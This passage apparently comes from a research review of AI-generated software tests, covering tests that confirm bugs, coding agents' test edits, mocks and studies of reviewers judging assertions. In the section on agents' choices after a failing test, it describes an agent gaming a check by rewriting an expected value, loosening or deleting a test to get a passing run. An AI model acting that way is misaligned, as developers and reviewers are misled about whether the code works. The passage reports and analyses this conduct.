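These shares are much lower than the 60% to 68% that Mathews and Nagappan found, but the two studies count different things. If each test had a 15% chance of confirming a bug, independently of the others, 62% of six-test suites would contain at least one that did. The studies also used different faults. Charoosaei and colleagues kept only faults that the projects' existing tests had missed, and most of their generated tests either didn't trigger the fault or didn't check its effect.

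The results also vary widely between pull requests. In 92 of the 145, at least one fault led to a bug-confirming test, and in one pandas pull request, 85% of 39 tests confirmed the fault. The estimates for whole projects are therefore imprecise. For SciPy, for example, the 95% interval runs from 8.4% to 26.2%.

#### Tests that expect an error

Between 37% and 57% of the bug-confirming tests, depending on the project, checked that the code raised an error, compared with only 3% to 9% of the bug-revealing tests. In an example from SciPy, the seeded fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings caused an error. The generated test asserted that the default call should raise this error.

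Repair may explain much of this pattern, although the study doesn't test that. If an ordinary call crashes, a model that has to make its test pass can write the test to expect the crash. These tests may also be the easiest for a reviewer to catch, since few programmers would want a function's default call to fail.

Even without the tests that expect errors, bug-confirming tests were 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as bug-revealing ones.

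#### How much the acceptance rule explains

The generator kept revising each test until it passed on the faulty code, which favoured tests that confirm the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues say this rule explains part of the gap. They had no comparison in which the model could leave a failing test alone, and they classified only the last version of each test, so it's unclear how many of the bug-confirming tests started out correct. The experiment is fair evidence of what such tools deliver, but weaker evidence of how often the model itself got the intended behaviour wrong.

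The faults were also artificial. The researchers found that many of the bug-revealing tests caught obvious and unrealistic changes, and their third step removed any fault that the model couldn't write a test for. Both points suggest that bug-revealing tests would be even rarer with real faults. But some of the seeded faults, such as a default call that always crashes, would probably not last long in real use, whatever the tests asserted.

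Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model in the study. A stronger model might notice more faults, but Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that it might also be better at following the instruction to make the test pass, which would make the problem worse.

### What happens as the project changes

To see how long bug-confirming tests last, the researchers added each fault to the code again at every later pull request in the project, then ran its test with and without the fault. They followed 2,480 tests for a median of four to nine months, depending on the project.

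| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test still confirmed the fault at the end | 85.5% | 82.8% | 90.9% |
| Someone had rewritten the faulty code | 14.3% | 17.2% | 8.7% |
| Test had come to reveal the fault | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| A developer's test failed on the fault at some point | 36.3% | 6.1% | 7.6% |

The survival rates are high partly because the simulation never fixed a fault or corrected a generated test. A test that asserts faulty behaviour will normally keep passing until that behaviour changes, so the first row mostly measures how rarely anyone rewrote the faulty code. It doesn't show how long such a test would last if people were using the software and reporting bugs.

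Ordinary development rarely turned a wrong test into a useful one. This happened to seven tests, all in pandas, and only by accident. In five of them, the fault had replaced a name in a list of required packages with an empty string. A later rewrite of the function tried to load every package on the list and crashed on the empty name.

The last row is more informative because it depends on tests that the projects' developers wrote. In Qiskit and pandas, more than 90% of the faults never made a developer's test fail during the period. In SciPy, over a third of the faults eventually made one fail. A project where that happened would have two conflicting tests, and neither the faulty nor the corrected code would pass both.

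#### Adding up faults

A project that accepts generated tests for every change could end up with many wrong tests. Charoosaei and colleagues simulated this by starting at one pull request and stepping through the later ones. At each step they added a randomly chosen fault and its bug-confirming test, if one was available in a file that didn't already have a fault. They kept all the earlier faults in the code. They ran 246 simulations from 91 starting points.

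By the end, SciPy contained an average of 13 faults and the other two projects 10 or 11, with up to 24 in the longest runs. Between 83% and 92% of the faults still had a working test that confirmed them. In 44,974 checks, a test that confirmed one fault failed because of the other faults only 55 times.

The projects' own tests detected at least 30% of the accumulated faults in SciPy, 14% in Qiskit and 21% in pandas. The researchers counted a fault as detected only if a developer's test failed both with all the faults present and with that fault alone. If cases where a test failed only with all the faults present are included, the figures could be as high as 57%, 34% and 41%.

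The researchers call the simulation a deliberately adverse stress test and don't present it as a model of how real faults build up. It adds a fault whenever it can, along with a test that confirms the fault. The number of wrong tests in a real project would depend on how often its merged changes are faulty, how often the generated tests confirm those faults, and how many of these tests reviewers reject. The simulation mainly shows that such tests can build up without conflicting with one another, so their number could grow without any warning.

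### The cost to a later fix

A bug-confirming test does its most direct harm when someone fixes the bug. Once a programmer corrects the shipping function, `fee(50) == 5` fails even though the fix is right. In a project with thousands of tests, the programmer may not know where this one came from, and a test that starts failing after a change normally indicates a mistake in the change.

Charoosaei and colleagues note that working out whether the fix or the test is wrong can mean going through recent changes to both the code and the tests. This takes longer if the shop's rule isn't written down, because the test may look like the best record of it. Mathews and Nagappan are also concerned that developers would no longer know whether a failing test points to a problem in the code or only in the test. If developers guess wrong, they may undo a correct fix.

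Correcting `find_sum` would make all five of Copilot's assertions fail. Because the assertions share one mistake, five failures are hardly stronger evidence against the fix than one.

Neither study measured how long programmers take to resolve such a failure or how often they make the wrong choice. They may resolve it quickly and correctly when the bug report is clear and only one test fails. As with any regression test, the failure can also be a useful warning if something else depends on the old fee.

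### Writing new tests after each change

One way to stop old mistakes from building up would be to discard the generated tests after each change and have a model write new ones. An experiment by Haroon and colleagues gives some idea of what this would involve. They had eight models write tests for short public programs before and after a one-line change.

The new tests were often different from the old ones. The researchers matched a new test with an old one if both ran the same lines of code. After a change in behaviour, only 29% of tests had a match, and the models added an average of 9.7 tests and dropped 8.8. After harmless edits such as renaming a variable, even fewer (18%) had a match. The new sets were also less thorough, and branch coverage fell from 76% to 61% after behaviour changes and to 69% after harmless edits.

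Replacing all the tests would also defeat the purpose of regression testing. If the shipping rule worked last month and someone broke it today, an old test that expects free shipping on an order of 50 will fail. A new test that a model writes from today's code may instead expect a fee of 5 and pass.

Haroon and colleagues had the models repair tests that didn't compile, but kept tests whose assertions failed. About a fifth of all the tests expected the original behaviour, and would have revealed bugs if the changes had been bugs. A tool that kept only passing tests would have discarded all of them. Charoosaei and colleagues had the model keep revising failing tests, and fewer than 5% of the tests revealed the fault. The models and programs in the two studies differ too much to attribute the whole gap to repair.

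The filter also affects which model looks best. After the behaviour changes, the average pass rate was 83% for GPT-5 Mini's tests and 56% for GPT-5.2's. Haroon and colleagues count such failures as mistakes and describe GPT-5 Mini as highly resilient. If the same changes were accidental, GPT-5.2's failing tests would be more useful, and a team that chose its model by pass rate would pick the one whose tests are less likely to reveal the changes.

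## Coding agents that write tests during their own work

A dedicated test generator can keep, discard or rewrite a test, but it doesn't change the program. A coding agent edits files, runs programs and reacts to the results over many steps, and it can change either the test or the program. It also decides which tests to write, when to run them and when the work is finished.

### The choice after a failing test

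Suppose a developer asks an agent to add express delivery to the shipping function, which still charges 5 on an order of exactly 50. The agent reads the code, adds a branch for express orders and writes a few tests. One is `fee(50) == 0`, because many shops offer free shipping once an order reaches a round number. The test fails, and the message shows that the function returned 5.

The agent now has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. Fixing the code means finding the faulty condition, changing behaviour that nobody asked it to change, and rerunning everything in case another test depends on the old fee. Changing the test only requires replacing 0 with 5, and the failure message already contains the new value. The test is then certain to pass, and no other test can fail as a result. Changing the expected result is therefore less work, whichever side is wrong. Loosening the assertion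 or deleting the test takes about as little work.

Changing the test is often the right choice too, because the mistake is often in the test. The agent could tell which one is wrong from the shop's rule, but it may not have the rule. If the developer had instead passed on a complaint from a customer who paid a fee of 5 on an order of 50, the agent would have known the right fee.

An agent makes an honest error if it writes 5 as the expected fee because it wrongly concludes that the shop means to charge 5. If it has worked out that the fee should be 0 and writes 5 anyway to get a passing run, it is gaming the check. Both leave the same line in the project, so researchers can't distinguish them from the final files alone. They also need different remedies, since a clearly written rule would prevent only the error.

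### How often agents write tests, and what the tests check

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines six leading models of late 2025. Each had attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of reported problems in open-source Python projects. The agents worked through shell commands, and their instructions recommended testing edge cases but didn't require any new tests. A problem counted as solved if the agent's code passed tests that the agent never saw.

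| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The three models that most often wrote test files solved the fewest problems. A comparison of only six models doesn't show that writing tests does harm. GPT-5.2 may also have tested more than the table shows, because the count leaves out the project's existing tests and short checks typed into the command line.

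Much of what the agents wrote in these files didn't check anything automatically. The files contained 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions, excluding GPT-5.2, which wrote too few files. A line such as `print(fee(50))` has no expected result. The agent reads the printed 5 and judges whether it looks right, so an agent that has misread the shop's rule will see nothing wrong. For each of the other models, between 52% and 60% of the assertions checked for an exact value, as `fee(50) == 5` does.

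Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for four of the models. They told two to write at least one new test file and the other two to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks on which the agent started or stopped as told | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 |
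| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 problems it had missed before and missed 27 it had solved, but each model ran only once per instruction, so ordinary variation between runs could explain this. Token use changed more clearly. GPT-5.2 used 9% more input tokens when told to write tests, and Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer when told not to.

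One possible explanation is that a model's new tests repeat the assumptions behind its code, and so rarely lead it to revise that code. The experiment can't confirm this, because agents that wrote no test files could still run existing tests and print values. It also doesn't show that new tests are useless for solving problems. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The count of solved problems also doesn't measure whether a test would be useful to the project later.

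Newer models usually include test changes in their patches (sets of code changes). *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 successful patches from 18 models on the same benchmark in November 2026. The agents changed a test file in 81.5% of the patches, and the rate ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. This study used GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, so the different tool may explain some of the change since 2025.

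In about half of the patches with test changes, the agent wrote all of its tests after its last necessary edit to the code. The logs show a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards for only 8.7% of these patches. That share was 38.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 29.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, although Claude Opus 5.5 solved the most problems of all 18 models. A test written after the fix may still be able to detect the bug, but the agent has no evidence of that unless it runs the test on the old code.

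### What the agents' passing checks show

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how many passing checks could have revealed the bug. They gave 110 reported problems to GPT-5.6 Sol, half of them from a collection of issues filed after the model's training data ended. Once the agent had made its first edit to the program, they saved the code each time it ran a check. They later reran each check on the original faulty code and on the developers' fix.

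The agent's checks included existing tests, new tests and small scripts. The table covers the 2,548 checks that passed on the agent's code and gave usable results on the other two versions.

| Original code | Developers' fix | Checks | What a pass on the agent's code shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1,007 (39.5%) | The agent's code no longer has the fault that the check detects |
| Fails | Fails | 370 (14.5%) | The code has changed, but the check also rejects the developers' fix |
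| Passes | Passes | 1,141 (44.8%) | Nothing about the bug, only that something else still works |
| Passes | Fails | 30 (1.2%) | The check confirms the original bug |

When the agent got no feedback on its checks, 23.8% of its runs ended with a submitted patch and only passing checks from the last two rows. The developer would see a fix and a passing run, but the checks would also have passed with the bug still in place.

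Checks that confirmed the original bug were far rarer than bug-confirming tests were in the experiments on test generators. The agent had a report describing the bug and had already started to change the faulty code, so it had less reason to copy the old behaviour.

The 370 checks in the second row, which pass on the agent's new code but fail on the reference version, may be a bigger concern. If the agent's fix was wrong, such a check confirms a new bug. If the fix was right, the check is too narrow, for example because it requires the agent's own wording of an error message. The share of passing checks that confirmed a bug, old or new, is therefore between 1.2% and 15.7%.

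When Xu and Wu told the agent whether each passing check also passed on the original code, the share of runs that ended without informative evidence fell to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% for a general reminder. The agent solved about the same share of problems with this feedback (66.8%) as with the reminder (66.0%).

Even a relevant test can pass on a wrong patch. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, in which the agent got at least one of its tests to pass. In about half, the first passing test run included the file or module that the hidden tests belong to, yet 28% of those patches failed the hidden tests. When the agent had run only its own script, 40% failed.

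Undetected mistakes do more harm when an agent keeps building on its own code. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, developed 73 software features in two to ten stages each. Nobody told them whether a stage had passed the hidden tests. The agents succeeded at the first stage in 62.7% of cases, but the complete feature worked in only 28.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% for the first stage and 49.3% for the complete feature.

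After a failed stage, the agents passed the hidden tests for the next stage's new behaviour in 22.6% of cases, compared with 70.2% after a successful one. Some of this gap may arise because some features are difficult at every stage. But Wang and colleagues found inherited defects in 72.9% of the later stages that failed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error, and its own tests rarely covered earlier stages.

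### When agents change existing tests

Agents also have to deal with a project's existing tests. If a developer deliberately changes what a program does, some old tests should fail, and the right response is to update them. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) tested how well agents do this and describes a case from jsoup, a Java library that processes web pages. A 12-line change affected five tests in three files. Claude Code, Codex CLI and a third agent configuration all repaired the three tests that failed, giving them correct new expected results.

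Codex CLI found the tests to change by running them and seeing which failed, and it stopped once everything passed and coverage was high enough. It therefore missed stale tests, which still pass but no longer describe the intended behaviour. If a shop lowered its free-shipping limit from 50 to 40, a test named `orders_over_50_ship_free` that checks an order of 80 would still pass, but its name would give later readers the wrong limit.

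Agents in public projects also update expected results. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) examined 1,262 fixes for slow or wasteful code that six agent products, including Copilot, Codex and Devin, had proposed in 582 public repositories. The agents changed tests in 37% of the fixes, and in 30% of those, they adapted existing tests to the new code.

Many adaptations came from one project, the programming language Mochi, which stores its compiler's expected output in files. In one fix, Codex made the compiler produce a faster instruction for adding whole numbers. Its only test change was to rename that instruction and others like it in six stored files. The update was legitimate because the output was supposed to change, but it added no checks, and nobody timed the faster instruction. An agent that regenerates such files from the program's output will also record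 any accidental change as correct.

Qi and colleagues found that only three of the 472 fixes with test changes removed tests. They recorded what changed but not why, so their counts don't distinguish justified updates from deliberate weakening. The clearest cases of weakening are still the two interface tests that a repair system loosened or deleted in Lee's study, and even the reports of those cases don't show whether the model had identified the tests as correct.

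### What the tests missed in merged fixes

Qi and colleagues also reran 30 fixes that maintainers had merged into the projects' code. They selected fixes that changed a test and that they could run, so the sample doesn't represent all agent fixes. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of the claimed speed-up, and nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower.

The tests that came with the fixes rarely checked speed. They also passed on the old code in 17 of the 28 cases where the researchers could run them on it. This is normal for tests of a program's results, since making code faster shouldn't change what it returns. But a speed test should fail on the slow version, and only two of the 30 fixes had speed tests that did. Elsewhere in the study, Copilot added a speed test that required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 41 microseconds,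 so the function could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

In 14 of the 30 merged fixes, the new code also behaved differently on inputs that the agent's tests never tried, and the fix's description didn't mention the change. In ten of these, the new code failed or returned a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. One fix to a Java library replaced a simple search with a faster one that works only on sorted data. The new search missed a key when someone had added the keys in descending order, and the project later had to repair the code.

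These tests missed the inputs where the old and new code behaved differently, even though they ran a median of 89% of the changed lines that affected speed. Their expected results weren't necessarily wrong. An agent could have found many of the missed inputs without knowing the intended behaviour. A performance fix normally doesn't change the results, so the agent could have compared the new code's results with the old version's and investigated any difference.

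### Stand-ins that restate the code

When testing code, programmers often replace part of the program with a stand-in, usually called a mock. This lets them test a payment function, for example, without charging a real card. A mock returns whatever the test's author specifies, so a test with too many mocks can pass without running the code that matters.

Suppose a function `checkout(total)` calls `fee` to get the shipping fee and adds it to the bill. A test could replace `fee` with a stand-in that always returns 5 and then assert `checkout(50) == 55`. The test passes without running the real `fee`, so it can't detect a bug there. It will also pass after someone fixes `fee`, so it isn't a bug-confirming test by the strict definition. The test might also assert that `checkout` called `fee` exactly once. That assertion repeats how the programmer wrote `checkout`, and it could fail after someone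 reorganises the code without changing any bill.

Copilot wrote a test of this sort in one of the fixes that Qi and colleagues studied. The fix cached a user's name so that a page with many items wouldn't look it up repeatedly. The test replaced the real lookup with a stand-in, requested the name twice from the new code, and asserted that only one lookup took place. This shows that the cache works, but not that the page needs it. The maintainer rejected the fix within 90 minutes because the project already had a way to cache such values.

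In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) counted stand-ins in more than 1.2 million commits (saved code changes) from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agent commits added stand-ins, compared with 26% of other commits. In repositories where agents were more active, the figures were 36% and 28%.

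The study identified stand-ins by words such as "mock" and "fake" in the code, and didn't judge whether each one was necessary. Some commits without an agent's name on them probably also contain AI-written tests, which would make the two groups look more alike. The figures are good evidence that agents use stand-ins more often, but not that they overuse them.

*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines test quality. Its example of the difficulty is a payment function that calls a bank up to three times if the connection fails. The test replaces the bank with a stand-in that fails on the first call and accepts the payment on the second. A correct function then stops, but a faulty one requests authorisation again. Both report success, so an assertion about the result passes for both, and only an assertion that the stand-in received exactly two calls reveals the fault.

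A model given the faulty function could count three calls and write 3 as the expected number. The test would then confirm the extra authorisation.

The researchers removed the stand-ins and related assertions from tests for 165 pieces of Java and Python code, then had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three coding agents fill in the missing parts. The agents could run their tests and revise them, so many more of their Java tests worked. But their stand-ins were no more faithful to the reference tests, and their assertions were no better at detecting faults in how the program used its other parts. More time helped the agents somewhat in getting tests to run but did not improve fidelity. A passing run means that the test and the code agree, which can happen as easily with a badly chosen stand-in as with a good one.

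### Do stronger models write better tests?

They generally do on code that works. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave models 90 test-writing tasks in large open-source projects. The tests had to pass on the working code and fail after the researchers replaced the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. Another model also judged whether the tests covered a list of cases written by experienced engineers.

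With the same simple agent software, success rates ranged from 18.6% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, with GPT-5.4 at 40.0%. On a subset of 30 tasks, each new Claude Opus version from 4.1 to 4.7 did better than the last. The better models also wrote fewer, more precise tests, so the number of tests is a poor guide to their quality.

The best models still failed more than half the time. In one task, the function under test was supposed to process incoming email, but the stub only returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested it on two already-processed messages and asserted that it returned 0, made no calls and left both messages in place. The stub passes all three assertions. A test that required the function to read a new message or delete one would have exposed the stub. Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents often tested many situations, but with assertions too weak to distinguish working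 code from broken code.

A test can pass the stub check even if its expected result is wrong. The bug-confirming test `fee(50) == 5` would pass the check because it succeeds on the faulty shipping function and fails on a stub that returns nothing.

Goel and colleagues used smaller faults and newer models. They put 1,962 mutants into code that the agents had successfully fixed. The agents' own tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 77.1% for the benchmark's hidden tests and 45.6% for the projects' older tests in the same files. The agents' tests also caught 102 mutants that the hidden tests missed. These tests would help catch bugs that someone later introduces by accident.

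In the same study, Goel and colleagues measured how much agents' tests leave unchecked by removing each block of an agent's code whenever the agent's own tests still passed without it. After the removals, 13.4% of the 2,495 patches failed the hidden tests. The procedure always kept at least one block, which left 1,468 patches unchanged, so the failures came from the other 1,027, about a third of which must have lost code they needed. In most of the mistaken removals, neither the agent's tests nor the existing tests covered the behaviour that the removed code provided.

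All of these patches were successful, so the study can't show what the same models assert when their code is wrong. Xu and Wu have a small comparison that includes wrong patches. On 20 tasks, 40.5% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs ended with only uninformative passing checks, compared with 18.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Sol solved more problems than Terra in the study by Goel and colleagues, so this result fits the view that stronger models check their work better, but it covers only two models from one company. Sol's figure fell from 18.9% to 8.3% on the same tasks when Xu and Wu made it plan its work and complete a separate verification phase before submitting, so the way an agent works can also matter a good deal.

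## Experiments with programmers who judge generated tests

When a generator or an agent writes `fee(50) == 5` and the test passes, the last safeguard is a person who reads the assertion and knows that an order of 50 should ship free. Several experiments have measured how often people notice such mistakes, and the results depend heavily on the task participants were given.

### Judging assertions about a function's output

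*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on assertions from language models. Its main experiment had 86 participants who could read Python, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each question in the online survey showed a short function, a description of what it should do, and an assertion about its output. Participants decided whether the assertion was correct and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

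The 26 functions came from HumanEval, and each had one correct and one incorrect assertion. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now old models, had written the assertions for an earlier study. The researchers told participants to assume the code was right, so nobody had to look for bugs in it.

These assertions are general conditions that should hold for every input. For the shipping function, one such condition might be that the fee is always 0 or 5.

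Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They still did better than guessing overall, and their approval was some evidence that an assertion was correct, because they accepted only 51% of the incorrect assertions.

The formula for a passing run also shows how much human review helps. Suppose 200 of 1,000 assertions are wrong and reviewers judge them as accurately as these participants did. They would accept 102 wrong assertions and 591 correct ones, so the share of wrong assertions would fall from 20% overall to 14.7% among accepted assertions. They would also reject 209 correct assertions, more than twice the 98 wrong ones they would catch.

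Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. They had designed the experiment to study comments and noticed the gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect assertions only during early analysis. The gap is therefore an exploratory finding, although it is far too large to be due to chance.

### A wrong assertion that nearly everyone accepted

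One of the functions, `common`, takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion for it was:

```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Here `ret` is the function's result. In the assertion, `sorted` handles the order and `value in l2` selects the shared elements. The condition `ret.count(value) == 1` seems meant to exclude repeats, but it counts values in `ret`, which already has none, so it removes nothing. If `l1` contains a shared value twice, so does the list on the right. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion compares this with `[1, 1]` and fails.

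The function's description includes two examples, and the assertion passes on both because neither repeats an element in the first list. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong.

The researchers chose five functions, including `common`, for follow-up interviews. Three had the largest differences in accuracy between the correct and the incorrect assertion, and two had the smallest. The table shows how often participants in the main experiment accepted each assertion. Each figure is based on roughly 10 to 20 answers.

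| Function | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 90% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 18% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 82% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 25% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 40% |

For the first three functions, participants gave nearly the same verdict on both assertions. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that developers may be inclined to accept whatever an AI system writes. That can't be the whole explanation, because most participants rejected both assertions for `match_parens`, including the correct one.

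In the interviews, ten developers judged assertions for these five functions while thinking aloud. They did best when they could compare an assertion with the description piece by piece. For example, one developer noticed that the assertion for `any_int` left out the requirement that all the numbers be integers. The developers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of their 50 answers, and seven of those were wrong.

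When the programmers worked through an example that broke an assertion, they were usually confirming a suspicion they already had. This habit gives little protection against an assertion that looks right at first, like the one for `common`.

### Confidence and explanatory comments

Participants' average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5 in all four cases, whether the assertion was correct or not and whether they judged it correctly or not. A rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so these averages alone don't prove overconfidence. But they are too similar for a team to use its reviewers' confidence to decide which assertions need a second look.

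Response times differed more. Participants took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one.

Some questions also included a comment explaining the assertion. Good comments matched the assertion exactly, while misaligned ones left out a condition, added one that wasn't in the assertion, or did both. For example, an incomplete comment on the correct assertion for `common` included the conditions that the result is sorted and that its elements appear in both lists, but left out the condition that it has no repeats.

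The researchers had predicted, in a plan registered in advance, that comments would help, but even exact comments brought no significant improvement over no comment. Incomplete comments lowered the odds of a right answer by 42% compared with exact ones. Programmers were right 54.3% of the time with an incomplete comment and 62.7% with none, yet they were more confident with the incomplete comment (4.25 against 3.99). The harm to accuracy is tentative because its p-value was 0.037 and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

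Exact comments may help so little because they describe the assertion rather than the intended behaviour. For `fee(50) == 5`, an exact comment would be "the fee for an order of 50 is 5". This repeats the mistake in English, so only a reader who already knows the shop's rule would notice it.

### Are single expected values easier to judge?

Ordinary unit tests should be easier to judge than general conditions. To reject a general condition, a reader has to find an input that breaks it, whereas a unit test supplies the input and the reader only has to work out the correct output. If the mistake about `common` had been written as `common([1, 1, 2], [1, 4]) == [1, 1]`, most people would probably have noticed the repeated 1. Some tools ask people to approve individual examples for this reason.

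Kaufman and colleagues' data provide weak evidence of this. The odds of a right answer were about twice as high for assertions that contained an arithmetic equality, but that comparison was one of several exploratory ones.

Honfi and Micskei (2017) studied recorded outputs directly in an older experiment, *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*. They planted three faults in each of two open-source C# projects, the Bitcoin library NBitcoin and the numerical library Math.NET. They then ran Microsoft's IntelliTest, a test generator that doesn't use language models, on the faulty code. IntelliTest recorded the code's outputs as expected results, so tests that reached a fault confirmed it.

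Fifty-four graduate students each judged 15 of these tests. They had comments describing the intended behaviour, and they could run and debug the code. The last column of the table below applies the earlier calculation to both experiments, starting from 20% wrong.

| Experiment | Wrong tests or assertions rejected | Correct ones accepted | Share still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues, general conditions | 49% | 74% | 14.7% |
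| Honfi and Micskei, Math.NET | 60% | 77% | 11.6% |
| Honfi and Micskei, NBitcoin | 77% | 80% | 6.8% |

The students caught more of the mistakes, which fits the view that single values are easier to judge. But they could also run the code and had just taken a course on testing, so the form of the assertion may not be the reason. They still missed many mistakes, and only two of the 54 students judged all 15 tests correctly.

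A larger version of the study, with 106 students and four projects, had a median error rate of 20%. *Classifying generated white-box tests* (Honfi and Micskei, 2021) illustrates the task with a function that should add up a given number of elements from a list. The test calls it on the first four elements of 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and expects 15. The correct sum is 22, but the code returns 15 because it stops one element too early. Since 15 looks plausible, a reader has to do the addition to notice the error.

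Gaps in the comments led participants to misjudge both incorrect and correct tests. In Math.NET, a function for counting combinations failed to reject invalid inputs. Its comment didn't mention this check, although the mathematical definition implies it, and the function's test was among the hardest to judge. In NBitcoin, more than half of the participants misjudged a correct test that expected an error the method's comment didn't mention.

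### Testers who started from EvoSuite's tests

In the two EvoSuite experiments, Fraser and colleagues measured how many faults people found when they began with generated tests. Every Java class contained five faults, and EvoSuite's assertions recorded the faulty behaviour. Participants had the class's documentation and an hour per class. The researchers told those using EvoSuite to edit its tests so that they failed wherever they revealed a fault.

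The table shows the average number of faults found per person, out of five. The second column gives the number that EvoSuite's initial tests could have revealed in the first experiment if someone had corrected every wrong assertion.

| Java class | Could have revealed | First experiment: EvoSuite / by hand | Second experiment: EvoSuite / by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Option` | 3.0 | 0.4 / 0.9 | 0.3 / 0.6 |
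| `Rational` | 2.9 | 2.3 / 2.6 | 1.9 / 1.2 |
| `DocType` | 2.6 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 |
| `ArrayIntList` | not included | not included | 0.8 / 0.1 |

None of the differences between EvoSuite and manual testing is statistically significant, but only a few people tested each class, so the experiments could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The second column is more informative. EvoSuite had already chosen inputs that exposed more than half of the faults in each class, so people only needed to replace the recorded results with the right ones. For `Option`, they found about one in eight of the faults those inputs exposed.

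In the first experiment, the number of wrong tests stayed fairly constant throughout the hour. At the end, testers who used EvoSuite on `Option` had an average of 8.5 tests that failed on the correct class, compared with 1.2 for those who worked by hand. In the second experiment, some people reduced the number of wrong tests, and on `Rational` the manual testers ended up with more of them than the EvoSuite users (9.5 against 5.1).

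Participants were also slow to give up on bad tests. In the first experiment, a configuration mistake made EvoSuite produce many tests for `DocType` that expected an error about a missing class. None of them pointed out the problem, and most kept working with the tests.

In the exit survey, 54 of 72 participants agreed that confirming a suggested assertion is easier than adding one. But only 19 of 73 agreed, even partially, that they were certain they had found all the bugs with EvoSuite, so they weren't generally overconfident. In the second experiment, they most often asked for comments explaining the tests. Later results from Kaufman and colleagues suggest that such comments might not have helped them judge the tests better.

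EvoSuite's tests are harder to read than a language model's. One EvoSuite test names a document type "MGRFCXLD" and expects that string to appear in a longer text. The more realistic names and values in a language model's tests could make a wrong result easier to spot or make it look more plausible. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of test.

### Testing with a language model's help

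The most favourable result comes from Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025), in *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*. They gave master's students an hour to find as many defects as possible in a Java library of lists and other collections. The 30 students in the analysis used language models of their choice, mainly ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and GitHub Copilot. The comparison group was 48 students who had tested the same library by hand in a study published in 2012.

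| Average per person | With a language model | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Branch coverage | 26% | 16% |
| Defects found, out of 38 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Tests that fail on the correct library | 5.1 | 2.7 |

Students with a language model found 76% more defects than students without one, a statistically significant difference. They also wrote nearly twice as many wrong tests, but only because they wrote more tests overall. Wrong tests made up 8.6% of the tests written with a model and 10.0% of those written without one.

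Ramler and colleagues call the wrong tests false positives. They identified these by running every test on the correct library, so their count would include any tests that confirmed bugs. At most 8.6% of the tests written with a model can therefore have confirmed a defect. That rate is low for a library with 38 defects, but the tests covered only a quarter of its branches, so they can't have reached every defect.

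The comparison wasn't randomised. The two groups were more than a decade apart, and students may have become better at testing in the meantime. Three of the 34 students in the new study withheld their results, perhaps because they had done badly. But the missing results can't explain the whole difference, since the ten best students with a model found 31 different defects between them, compared with 24 for the ten best without one.

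### Why the results differ

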